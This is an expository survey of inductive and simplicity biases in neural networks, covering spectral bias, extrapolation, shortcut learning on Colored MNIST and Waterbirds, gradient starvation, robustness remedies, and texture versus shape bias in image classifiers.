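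Recent theory extends the margin results beyond linear models. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) proves that Adam and the newer optimiser Muon also tend towards large margins, each by its own measure of the size of the weights. The result covers networks in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. But knowing which solution an optimiser tends towards is not enough to predict its accuracy. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) notes that two optimisers can fit the same data perfectly and have very different test errors, and that which one does better depends on how well its measure of size suits the data.

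### Smooth components come first

Gradient descent also learns some parts of a rule sooner than others. In linear regression, the error splits into independent components, each of which is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the step size and λ is an eigenvalue of XXᵀ that measures how strongly the training inputs vary in that component. In the run with one camel photograph, λ was 10 and the error halved at every step. With the same step size, a component with λ = 0.1 takes about 138 steps to halve.

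Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for very wide neural networks in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*. The eigenvalues here belong to the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the smooth components are easier to learn.

This preference for slow variation over rapid variation is called spectral bias. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, demonstrated it by training a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low frequencies first, even when the high ones had up to ten times the amplitude. In another experiment, they added rapidly varying noise to the labels of handwritten digits. The error against the true labels was lowest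 early in training, before the network began to fit the noise. A 2025 review of networks that solve differential equations, *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, reports the same order of learning with other optimisers. It describes this as a serious obstacle when a solution contains a wide range of frequencies.

Large image classifiers also have a bias toward smooth functions, but smoother functions are not always better. Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to make the learned function smoother near the examples of each class but less smooth overall. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength of the bias in CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their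 captions. Versions with a stronger bias did better on some out-of-distribution images, while versions with a weaker bias did better on images that an attacker had altered to cause mistakes.

Smoothness mainly determines how a rule runs between the training points. Beyond the last of them, many smooth continuations are still possible.

### A curve seen only from 0 to 2

Suppose a toy car accelerates from rest along a track, and its distance from the start after x seconds is x² metres. Four idealised learners are trained on data from the first two seconds and have to predict the distance after five seconds. All four fit the data closely, but each predicts a different distance.

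- A decision tree divides the time axis into intervals and predicts the average label within each. Its last interval has no upper end, so with fine enough intervals it predicts the last distance it saw, 4.
- A ReLU network with one input draws a chain of straight segments. There are no data after two seconds to create another bend, so the last segment simply continues. The slope of x² at 2 is 4, and the prediction is 4 + 4 × 3 = 16.
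- A Gaussian process is a kernel method, which predicts a weighted sum of the influences of the training examples. In a common version, the influence at distance d is e^(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. With ℓ = 0.5, the influence of the last example on the prediction at 5 is e⁻¹⁸, or about 0.00000002. Given a handful of examples, the process returns to the mean it assumed in advance, which here is 0.
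- A quadratic fit looks for the best curve of the form a + bx + cx², finds x² itself and predicts 25.

If the car keeps accelerating, the quadratic fit is exactly right. But there may be a wall at the four-metre mark, in which case the true curve flattens there.

| Learner | Prediction at 5 | Error if the car keeps accelerating | Error if a wall stops it at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 4 | 21 | 0 |
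| ReLU network | 16 | 9 | 12 |
| Gaussian process, short length scale | about 0 | 25 | 4 |
| Quadratic fit | 25 | 0 | 21 |

The ReLU network would be right if the motor cut out after two seconds and the car rolled on at constant speed. The Gaussian process would be right if someone had carried the car back to the start. No continuation is best in all four situations, and more measurements from the first two seconds would not help to choose one.

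The quadratic learner could only express quadratic curves, and three points determine such a curve, so its fit doesn't show that it understood the motion. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, argue that a model predicts reliably outside its training data only if its form matches the process that produced the data. They allow for exceptions such as the wall, where a learner whose predictions level off has a small error despite having learned nothing about the region. Leveling off also makes a learner underpredict a quantity that keeps rising, which is a concern when weather models forecast record storms.

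### Trained networks far from the data

Real networks behave much like the idealised one. Rocha and colleagues trained three small networks on x² between −3 and 3, then evaluated them from −6 to 6. The ReLU network continued in a straight line. The network with sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattened out at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the highest training label of 9. The network with GELU units stayed closest to the parabola in this range, but it too eventually becomes straight. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000.

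More data from the same range improved the fit only within that range. When Rocha and colleagues increased the training set for a ReLU network from 5 points to 150, its largest error between −3 and 3 fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because its bends were better placed.

A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so it eventually becomes linear. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens close to the data. They proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer networks approach a straight line along any direction from the origin, and that the deviation in slope shrinks in proportion to 1/distance. In their experiments with networks of different depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in predictions outside the training range. These networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root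 functions.

These networks can continue a linear function correctly if the training inputs extend in every direction from the origin. When Xu and colleagues held one feature constant in training, or allowed some features only one sign, errors outside the training data became much larger. Xu and colleagues connect this condition with shortcuts. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data lack some combinations of features, and the network may predict wrongly on them, as the linear model with the large background cue did.

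A suitable architecture can help a network extrapolate more kinds of function correctly. Two-layer networks whose units square their input did well on quadratic functions, but four-layer ones did not, because stacking the units produces higher powers. Xu and colleagues also found that graph networks, which process points and the links between them, could find shortest paths in graphs unlike those in training if their design already included the non-linear step of the calculation. An engineer has to know that step beforehand or search for it.

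### A straight line or a constant?

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a different pattern in networks with many input features. They tested image and text models on eight datasets with changes such as added noise, sketches in place of photographs, and reviews by new customers. As the inputs became less like the training data, the predictions moved closer to the best constant prediction, the one a model would make if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, and for a model trained on squared error, it is the average label. Under this pattern, the prediction for the toy car would be about 1.3 metres, the average of x² between 0 and 2.

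Kang and colleagues traced the effect through the layers. A trained layer responds mainly to a few directions in which the training inputs vary. Unfamiliar inputs align less with those directions, so their signal shrinks from one layer to the next until the output depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds. Together, those constants produce an output close to the best constant prediction.

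The pattern has exceptions. One network estimated age from photographs of faces. Its predictions moved towards the constant when the photographs were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when they contained speckled noise. It may have used rough texture as a sign of wrinkles.

An engineer can use the drift by choosing a task whose constant answer is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained networks to predict a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any given class is −3.5, so a network that predicts the average rewards will abstain. These networks abstained more often as the images became less like the training images, while ordinary classifiers almost never abstained.

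The constant predictions Kang and colleagues found are compatible with the straight lines Xu and colleagues found, because the two groups moved away from the data in different ways. Xu and colleagues used increasingly large inputs, while Kang and colleagues mostly changed an input's pattern and kept its overall size within the usual range. Kang and colleagues' theorem also applies only to inputs of length at most 1. Rocha and colleagues point to the design of the networks as well, because a classifier's output probabilities cannot grow without limit and normalisation layers keep the internal values within bounds. Normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because Kang and colleagues saw the same fading signal in networks without it.

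The findings do conflict for a ReLU network without normalisation when its inputs are both unfamiliar in pattern and very large. If the network also has no added constants, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the output by ten. Even if the layers weaken the signal, a large enough input makes up for it unless they reduce the signal to exactly zero. In a classifier, this growth leads to near-certainty about one class rather than a return to the class shares.

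Adding layer normalisation to the network prevents this growth. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) uses the fact that a very wide trained network gives the same predictions as a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the architecture. It proves that if such a network has at least one layer normalisation, its output stays bounded at any distance from the data, whatever the training set. In the paper's experiments, standard networks "explode", while outputs with layer normalisation stayed bounded even in practical tests such as predictions for proteins larger than any in training. Bounded predictions can still be wrong, and if the toy car keeps accelerating, their error grows without limit.

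## Coloured digits: when a simple cue wins over the right one

The networks in the last examples failed on inputs outside the range of their training data. A network can also fail on pictures whose parts are all familiar but combined in a new way, like the camel on a pasture. Researchers study this kind of failure with pictures they assemble themselves, so they know which cue is reliable and can decide how often another cue agrees with it.

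### Two standard tests

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Colored MNIST from handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognised every digit would match only 75 per cent of them. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80 per cent of one group of training pictures and 90 per cent of another, but in only 10 per cent of the test pictures.

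An ordinary network classified 87.4 per cent of the training pictures correctly but only 17.1 per cent of the test pictures, far worse than tossing a coin. The same kind of network scored 73.0 per cent on the test when all the pictures were grey.

A learner can fail this way without preferring simple rules, because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both training groups. Any learner that fits the training distribution well will rely on colour. It then fails because of a concept shift, since a red 3 usually has the label for high digits in training but the label for low digits in the test.

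The second test, Waterbirds, is closer to ordinary photography. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, combined photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes, placing most waterbirds in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard image network classified every training picture correctly and averaged 97.3 per cent accuracy in testing, but its accuracy was 60.0 per cent on the combination of bird and background where it did worst.

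The Waterbirds training data contain evidence against the background rule, which misclassifies the 56 pictures of waterbirds on land. But a network with enough weights can memorise those pictures as exceptions, which doesn't help it classify a new picture of a duck in a forest. High average accuracy hides this failure because unusual combinations of bird and background are rare.

### Two cues that are both good enough

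In Colored MNIST, colour is both the simpler cue and the better predictor, so a network could rely on it for either reason. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) separated the two reasons in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each of their 50,000 training pictures has a handwritten digit in one half and a CIFAR-10 photograph in the other. Zeros always appear with cars and ones with trucks. Either half is nearly enough to classify the picture, and a network given only the photographs reached 95.4 per cent accuracy.

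Four standard image networks all reached 100 per cent accuracy on the combined pictures. To find out which half the networks used, Shah and colleagues replaced one half at a time with the same half of a randomly chosen picture. The networks' answers became unrelated to the label when the digits were random, but their output hardly changed when the photographs were. A zero with a truck got almost the same score as a zero with a car, so the networks did not become less confident when the two halves disagreed.

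Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that feature allows. To control this number, they made artificial data with 50 coordinates. On the first coordinate, the classes lie on opposite sides of zero, so the boundary needs one piece. On each of the others, the classes alternate in five bands, so it needs four. Networks of several types relied on the first coordinate alone, even when there were 249 banded coordinates. When the researchers removed the first coordinate, the same networks learned the bands without error from the same number of examples, so their earlier reliance on the first coordinate was not due to a lack of data or flexibility.

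Networks can rely on the simple cue even when it is the worse predictor. In another dataset, the first coordinate could predict only 95 per cent of the labels, while each of the others, now with seven bands, could predict all of them. Shah and colleagues searched many training settings for the best one, but the networks still used the first coordinate and scored about 95 per cent on new data. Here the simplicity bias caused errors even though the new data was like the training data.

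They also proved, for a simplified version of the problem, that gradient descent leaves the weights on a three-band coordinate close to their small starting values. This holds even if the gap between the classes is much wider on that coordinate than on the simple one. The explanation therefore differs from the one for the linear model of camels and cows, which gave more weight to the larger cue. Because these earlier demonstrations depended on artificial datasets with easily defined features, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) later rigorously defined the bias for all networks with one hidden layer in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*.

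### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is one mechanism that can produce this behaviour. Let m be a network's output for an example, counted as positive when it favours the correct label. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to m has size 1/(1 + e^m). At the start of training, m is about 0, so the gradient is about 0.5. Suppose the network soon learns to use colour, which raises m to 5. The gradient drops to about 0.0067, roughly 75 times smaller than before. Learning to use shape could raise m further, but training now adjusts the weights for shape about 75 times more weakly. Only examples where colour predicts the wrong label still produce a large gradient. The pictures of digits with cars and trucks include no such examples, and Waterbirds has few enough for the network to memorise.

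Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, turned this idea into a theorem. They split what a network can learn into features, each with a strength s in the training data and a response z, which measures how far the trained network's output depends on it. The first feature starves the second if

dz₂ / d(s₁²) < 0,

so that making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. They proved that this happens in very wide networks trained with the logistic loss and a penalty on large weights, when two features of unequal strength occur partly in the same examples.

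A small change in the data can be enough for a simple cue to win. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the crescents slightly, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Neither longer training, the Adam optimiser nor the usual safeguards against overfitting restored the curved boundary.

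Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. The network can no longer keep reducing the loss by becoming more confident about one cue, so some gradient remains for the others. On Colored MNIST this raised test accuracy from 23.7 to 68.4 per cent. The network had still learned the colour rule. On blank pictures that contained only the reversed colours, it was right 9.4 per cent of the time, the same as the ordinary network. But it was less certain about colour, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour. Pezeshki and colleagues caution that they used the test pictures to help choose the settings for every method in this comparison, which nobody can do before the change in the data has happened. They also point out that starvation is useful when the data stay the same, because a network that ignores weak features has fewer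 ways to overfit.

### Bits for the rule and bits for its errors

Gradient starvation explains how an easy cue keeps its place once the network has learned it. It does not tell an engineer how much data would be enough to displace the cue. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer that question with description length. As Goldblum and colleagues did in their compression tests, they add the bits needed to state a rule p to the bits needed to encode N labels with its help. Apart from a part that is the same for every rule, the total is

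L(p) + N × D(p).

L(p) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label because the rule's probabilities differ from the true ones. Marty and colleagues model a trained network as a learner that picks the rule with the smallest total number of bits.

Suppose three rules are available for a set of coloured digits, with the following made-up costs.

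| Rule | Bits for the rule | Excess bits per label | Total for N = 1,000 | Total for N = 10,000 | Total for N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.30 | 400 | 3,100 | 300,100 |
| Shape | 1,000 | 0.05 | 1,050 | 1,500 | 51,000 |
| All cues together | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The shape rule takes 900 more bits to state than the colour rule but uses 0.25 fewer bits per label, so it needs fewer bits in total above 900/0.25 = 3,600 examples. The rule that combines all cues takes another 19,000 bits to state and uses 0.05 fewer bits per label than the shape rule, so it needs fewer bits in total above 19,000/0.05 = 380,000 examples. The shape rule therefore needs the fewest bits in total only between 3,600 and 380,000 examples.

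Below the first threshold, the colour rule makes too few errors to justify a longer rule, and more data helps because those errors add up. Above the second threshold, more data can do harm for the same reason. Shape still leaves a little unexplained, and with enough examples it becomes worthwhile to learn every quirk of the training data that explains the rest. The network then becomes less reliable if some of those quirks disappear in use.

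The useful range can also be wider, narrower or absent. More varied training pictures, in which colour and label disagree more often, might raise the number of bits the colour rule needs per label from 0.30 to 0.50, and the learner would then choose shape from N = 2,000. If stating the shape rule took more than about 16,700 bits, the learner would go straight from colour to all cues. If colour predicted every training label perfectly, the colour rule would need no extra bits, and the learner would not switch to shape however much data it had. In the digits with cars and trucks, the simple cue does predict every training label perfectly.

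To test the theory, Marty and colleagues measured L(p) for real networks using prequential coding, in which a network trains on the labels encoded so far and its predictions are used to encode the next batch. Its early predictions are poor, so the first labels take many bits to encode. They estimated L(p), the length of the rule, as the total number of bits used over the whole run beyond what the final network's predictions would need. By this measure, a simple rule is one that the network learns from few examples. They measured each cue separately by shuffling all the others, then calculated the training set size at which the rule giving the shortest total encoding should change.

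Both experiments again used pictures of coloured digits, and the task was to tell low digits from high ones. In the first, colour predicted 75 per cent of the labels and shape predicted all of them. In the second, the pictures came from two equally common sources with opposite colour codes, so colour alone was useless. The researchers also reversed 15 per cent of the labels, so shape predicted only 85 per cent of them. The last column of pixels in each picture held a watermark, one of 50 random patterns belonging to its source. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which colour code applied and get every label right.

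The networks switched cues at training set sizes close to those calculated. In the first experiment, they moved from colour to shape as the training set grew. In the second, their reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes and then fell as they learned the watermarks. They gave up colour at smaller sizes when it was a noisier cue, and they needed larger sizes to start using the watermarks when there were more to memorise. Across all the configurations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The points also lay close to the line where the two values are equal, which a high correlation alone does not guarantee.

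The theory starts from measurements of how quickly the same kind of network learns each cue alone, so it doesn't explain why colour is easier to learn than shape. It uses them to predict what happens when both cues are present, which the separate measurements don't show directly. It also partly answers Sterkenburg and colleagues' complaint that description length depends on the language, since the learner determines the language here.

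Marty and colleagues state several limits. Their candidate rules use separate sets of cues, some of them perfect predictors, while real cues often overlap and are only partly predictive. The calculation therefore gives a sudden switch, whereas the networks changed gradually and mixed cues for a while. They used only small networks with two hidden layers because the measurements require training a network from scratch at many sizes. They suggest that limiting the amount of training data can protect a network against complicated shortcuts. An engineer could use that advice only after finding the useful range, which depends on which cue will stay reliable.

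### Remedies and the information they need

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, point out that no training method can resolve underspecification from the labelled pictures alone. The learner needs other information to determine whether its users want it to recognise animals or backgrounds.

Sagawa and colleagues tested group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which gets that information from group labels. Someone labels both the bird and the background in every training picture, which gives four groups. Training then minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Users must therefore know the shortcut before they start.

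Group DRO did not work reliably for networks that fit all their training data, because it has nothing to correct in a group with no training errors. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0 to 76.9 per cent, but left it at 41.1 per cent on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the task is to recognise blond hair and few blond people are men. Sagawa and colleagues then made the penalty on large weights 10,000 times as strong as usual for Waterbirds, so that the network could no longer memorise the exceptions. Worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6 per cent with group DRO. Under ordinary training, the stronger penalty made the network rely more on the shortcut, and worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3 per cent, because a network that cannot fit every example keeps its average loss lowest by getting the rare ones wrong.

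Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that retraining only the last layer can be enough. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched its bird. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4 per cent, but rose to 94 per cent when they showed it the birds on plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

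Pretraining may have supplied much of this network's knowledge of birds, but Kirichenko and colleagues saw the same pattern without pretraining, in pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of the training pictures, they could recover the harder cue from the network's internal values almost as well as if it had been the only cue. When the digit always matched, they could still recover the harder cue if it was a second digit or a piece of clothing, but not well if it was a car or truck. A network that ignores the harder cue in its answers, as those of Shah and colleagues did, may therefore still have learned it.

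To remedy this, they replace the trained network's last layer with a new one trained on a small dataset in which all groups are equally common, and leave the other layers unchanged. They compared this method with others on Waterbirds.

| Method | Use of group labels | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Training a second network with more weight on examples that the first finds hard | to choose settings | 86.7% | 93.3% |
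| Discarding examples until all groups are the same size | to select training data and choose settings | 89.1% | not given |
| Group DRO | throughout training and to choose settings | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| Retraining the last layer | to balance a small set for retraining and choose settings | 92.9% | 94.2% |

All the remedies in the table use group labels somewhere, even if only to choose settings. Average accuracy falls because the background does help predict the label in pictures like the training set. Ordinary training also does much better here than the 60.0 per cent Sagawa and colleagues reported, so a remedy's apparent gain depends a good deal on how carefully researchers trained the network they compare it with.

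Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues designed Colored MNIST, can be used without identifying the shortcut in advance. It needs training data from at least two sources and a record of which example came from which. It then looks for internal features for which the same final classifier is best in every source. Shape meets this requirement because it predicts 75 per cent of the labels in both groups, but colour does not, because red is stronger evidence in the 90 per cent group than in the 80 per cent group. IRM reached 66.9 per cent accuracy on the reversed colours, compared with 17.1 per cent for ordinary training. The method assumes that the right cue is equally reliable in every source and the shortcut is not. If colour had matched the label in 85 per cent of both groups, IRM would have had no basis for rejecting it.

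Later tests of IRM were less favourable. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports that the practical version of IRM fails on variants of Colored MNIST, most clearly when colour is the stable cue and shape the unstable one. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used another set of coloured digits and found that IRM did no better than ordinary training, while removing the colour worked perfectly.

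*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports the broadest comparison. Its test suite, DomainBed, contains seven image datasets, each with several sources or styles of picture. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks with ordinary training and eight methods meant to improve on it, always testing on a source left out of training. They gave every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings, and none beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

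The result for Colored MNIST depended on how the settings were chosen. When they were chosen on held-out pictures from the training sources, IRM scored 51.8 per cent and ordinary training 52.0, averaged over the three possible test sources. When they were chosen by leaving out one training source at a time, the scores were 36.3 and 34.2. IRM clearly won, by 70.2 to 58.5, only when the settings were chosen on pictures from the test source. Held-out training pictures can favour the wrong network. If the test colours are the reversed ones, a network that goes by colour gets 80 to 90 per cent of the held-out training pictures right, and one that goes by shape gets at most 75, so choosing the more accurate network rejects the one that would still work on the test pictures.

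Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They do not claim that better methods are impossible, and they note that their ordinary networks benefited from a large architecture and strong data augmentation. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) later reported similar results for the reversed colours. Fourteen existing methods, including ordinary training and IRM, scored between 20 and 28 per cent. The paper's own method reached 59.9 per cent, a large gain, but its designers knew the test well.

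Another approach is to train many classifiers and choose among them afterwards. Teney and colleagues did this with a penalty that applies when two classifiers respond to the same changes in the input. They used pictures made of four blocks (a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph), each of which predicted the label in training. Without the penalty, 32 networks with different starting weights all used the handwritten digit and did no better than chance when only another block was informative. With 96 classifiers and the penalty, the best one for each block scored 95.8 per cent on handwritten digits, 84.7 on house numbers, 71.7 on clothing and 61.7 on photographs. Networks trained with only that block as a cue reached 99.7, 89.7, 77.4 and 68.7 per cent.

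Someone still has to pick a classifier from the collection. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest using a small labelled set from the new conditions or having an expert inspect which part of the picture each classifier uses. Their results assume the best possible choice. On PACS, a DomainBed dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the best of 64 classifiers scored 84.2 per cent on average with the penalty and 82.9 without it. The improvement is modest, but training with the penalty requires no information about how conditions will change, and the classifier can be chosen after they have changed.

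Some methods adjust the network after it has gone into use. The new pictures have no labels, so these methods usually change the network to make its predictions more confident, which means lowering their entropy. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* that very different networks can meet this objective equally well. They ran one such method five times on blurred photographs, changing only the random seed. The final entropy was almost identical each time, but accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 per cent.

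Shamsi and colleagues therefore adapt several copies of the network at once, push them apart and average their predictions instead of choosing one copy. This improved accuracy by about one to four percentage points on photographs with noise, blur and similar damage. The method needs no labels or description of the change, but it relies on confidence as a guide to accuracy, which fails when colours are reversed. When Pezeshki and colleagues showed an ordinary network blank pictures with reversed colours, it was wrong about nine times in ten and completely confident, so lowering the entropy of its predictions would barely change them.

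## Photographs: do image classifiers go by texture or by shape?

Researchers put the shortcut in the coloured digits, but ordinary photographs also contain several cues that usually agree. A picture of a cat shows both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so a network that recognises either one can do well on a test set of similar photographs. A well-known experiment from 2018 suggested that networks mostly use texture. Many researchers came to see this as a built-in bias of convolutional networks, a view that later experiments have changed.

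### Cat shapes with elephant skin

Convolutional networks could still classify pictures whose overall layout researchers had destroyed, but they did badly on sketches. Findings like these did not fit the usual view before 2018, which was that the networks combine edges into parts, such as wheels, and parts into whole objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested four convolutional networks on images in which texture and shape conflicted. The networks had been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

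They made 1,280 test images with style transfer, a technique that gives one picture the surface appearance of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. All four networks had classified the original objects and textures correctly, so they could recognise both classes in their usual form. Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on one of 16 icons, such as a cat, an elephant or a clock. The participants were told there was no right or wrong answer.

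Among the answers that matched one of the two classes, people went by shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, did so 22.1 per cent of the time, and the other three networks between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent. Many other answers matched neither class, because the automatic mixing made a substantial share of the images hard for both people and networks to recognise.

To test whether the same architecture could learn to use shape, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures went by shape 81 per cent of the time. It also worked well on ordinary photographs, with the correct class among its top five predictions for 82.6 per cent of them. By the same measure, the network trained on ordinary photographs scored 92.9 per cent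 on ordinary photographs but only 16.4 per cent on repainted ones.

Small patches of an ordinary photograph contain a lot of information about its class. Networks that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the correct class among their top five guesses for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs, but for only 10 per cent of repainted pictures when trained and tested on those instead. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the texture bias was "not by design but induced by ImageNet training data". They compared it to Occam's razor, since a network that can classify the photographs by texture gains little from learning much else.

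### How cropping hides the outline

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether networks find texture easier to learn than shape. Their cleanest test used large letters made up of small copies of another letter. In separate tasks, networks had to name the large letter or the small one, so shape and "texture" differed only in scale. ResNet-50 and the older network AlexNet learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the large letter.

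Standard data augmentation for training on ImageNet cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8 per cent of its area, and enlarges it. Such a piece may show an animal's fur but not its outline. When Hermann and colleagues cut out the centre of each photograph instead, the share of answers by shape rose in all four networks they tested. In ResNet-50, it rose from 19.5 to 28.4 per cent. Changing colours, blurring the pictures and adding noise also made the network rely less on texture, and combining these changes had a larger effect.

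| Training of ResNet-50 | Answers by shape | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| With colour changes, blur and noise | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Also with crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Also with more frequent changes and three times as much training | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

The last network went mostly by shape, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 5.5 percentage points. Texture is a useful cue in those photographs, just as the background is in Waterbirds. Relying on texture lowers accuracy on sketches, but the changes to training recovered only a small part of that loss.

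The training objective mattered much less. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on tasks that need no class labels, such as judging how far a picture had been rotated. Some of these tasks reduced the texture preference and others increased it, but the networks still went by texture most of the time under every objective and architecture. Their internal values still contained shape information, like the neglected cues that Kirichenko and colleagues recovered.

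Hermann and colleagues attribute the preference for texture to training on ImageNet, not to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. They use "inductive bias" to mean the architecture and the learning process. If the term instead covers everything apart from the training examples, it includes random cropping, because an engineer chose it. Engineers routinely use random cropping to reduce overfitting, and few would have expected it to make outlines less useful to the network.

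A cue's usefulness also depends on which classes the network has to tell apart. Dai, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Image Feature Biases Exhibited by Deep CNN Models*, trained networks to tell pigs either from cats, dogs and lions or from hippopotamuses, walruses and sea lions. They then smoothed away the pigs' texture. Accuracy on pigs fell more in the second task, where the pig was the only animal with plenty of hair.

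### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the mixed images never isolated texture. Some of the "textures" were many copies of an object side by side, so they contained the object's contours and parts as well as its colour. Style transfer also spread the texture over the background, which gave the network more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have made them more likely to choose the shape class.

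Burgert and colleagues also distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. A network may follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues and still classify accurately when that cue is missing. They therefore weakened one cue at a time in 800 photographs and measured the remaining accuracy. To disturb the overall shape, they cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. A six-by-six grid also broke up local shape, such as the form of a head or a wheel. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names instead of icons, and could press "not clear" when they did not recognise a picture.

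| Share of original accuracy kept | Overall shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| DeiT, a transformer | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

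The standard ResNet50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when texture was weakened, but only 28 per cent when local shape was disturbed. Shuffling the pieces of a picture leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so a network that used only texture should classify shuffled pictures almost as well as whole ones. With the same architecture, more varied augmentation, stronger penalties and longer training raised the 28 per cent to 62 per cent. Modern methods did not help every network, however. EfficientNet, another convolutional network, kept only 24 per cent of its accuracy when local shape was disturbed.

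The two losses are not directly comparable, because the researchers removed much more shape than texture. By their measures, the filter left about 52 per cent of the texture, while shuffling the small pieces left about 18 per cent of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges, which might themselves confuse a network. The researchers also counted an answer as correct only if the network gave it a probability above one half. If the most probable class counts instead, the standard network keeps 36 per cent of its accuracy without local shape.

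The choice of photographs affected the texture result more. A ResNet50 had classified most of the 800 with great confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the network kept an average of 62 per cent of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24 per cent when local shape was disturbed. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88 per cent of the classes. Local shape mattered unusually little for classes such as zebra, corn and stone wall.

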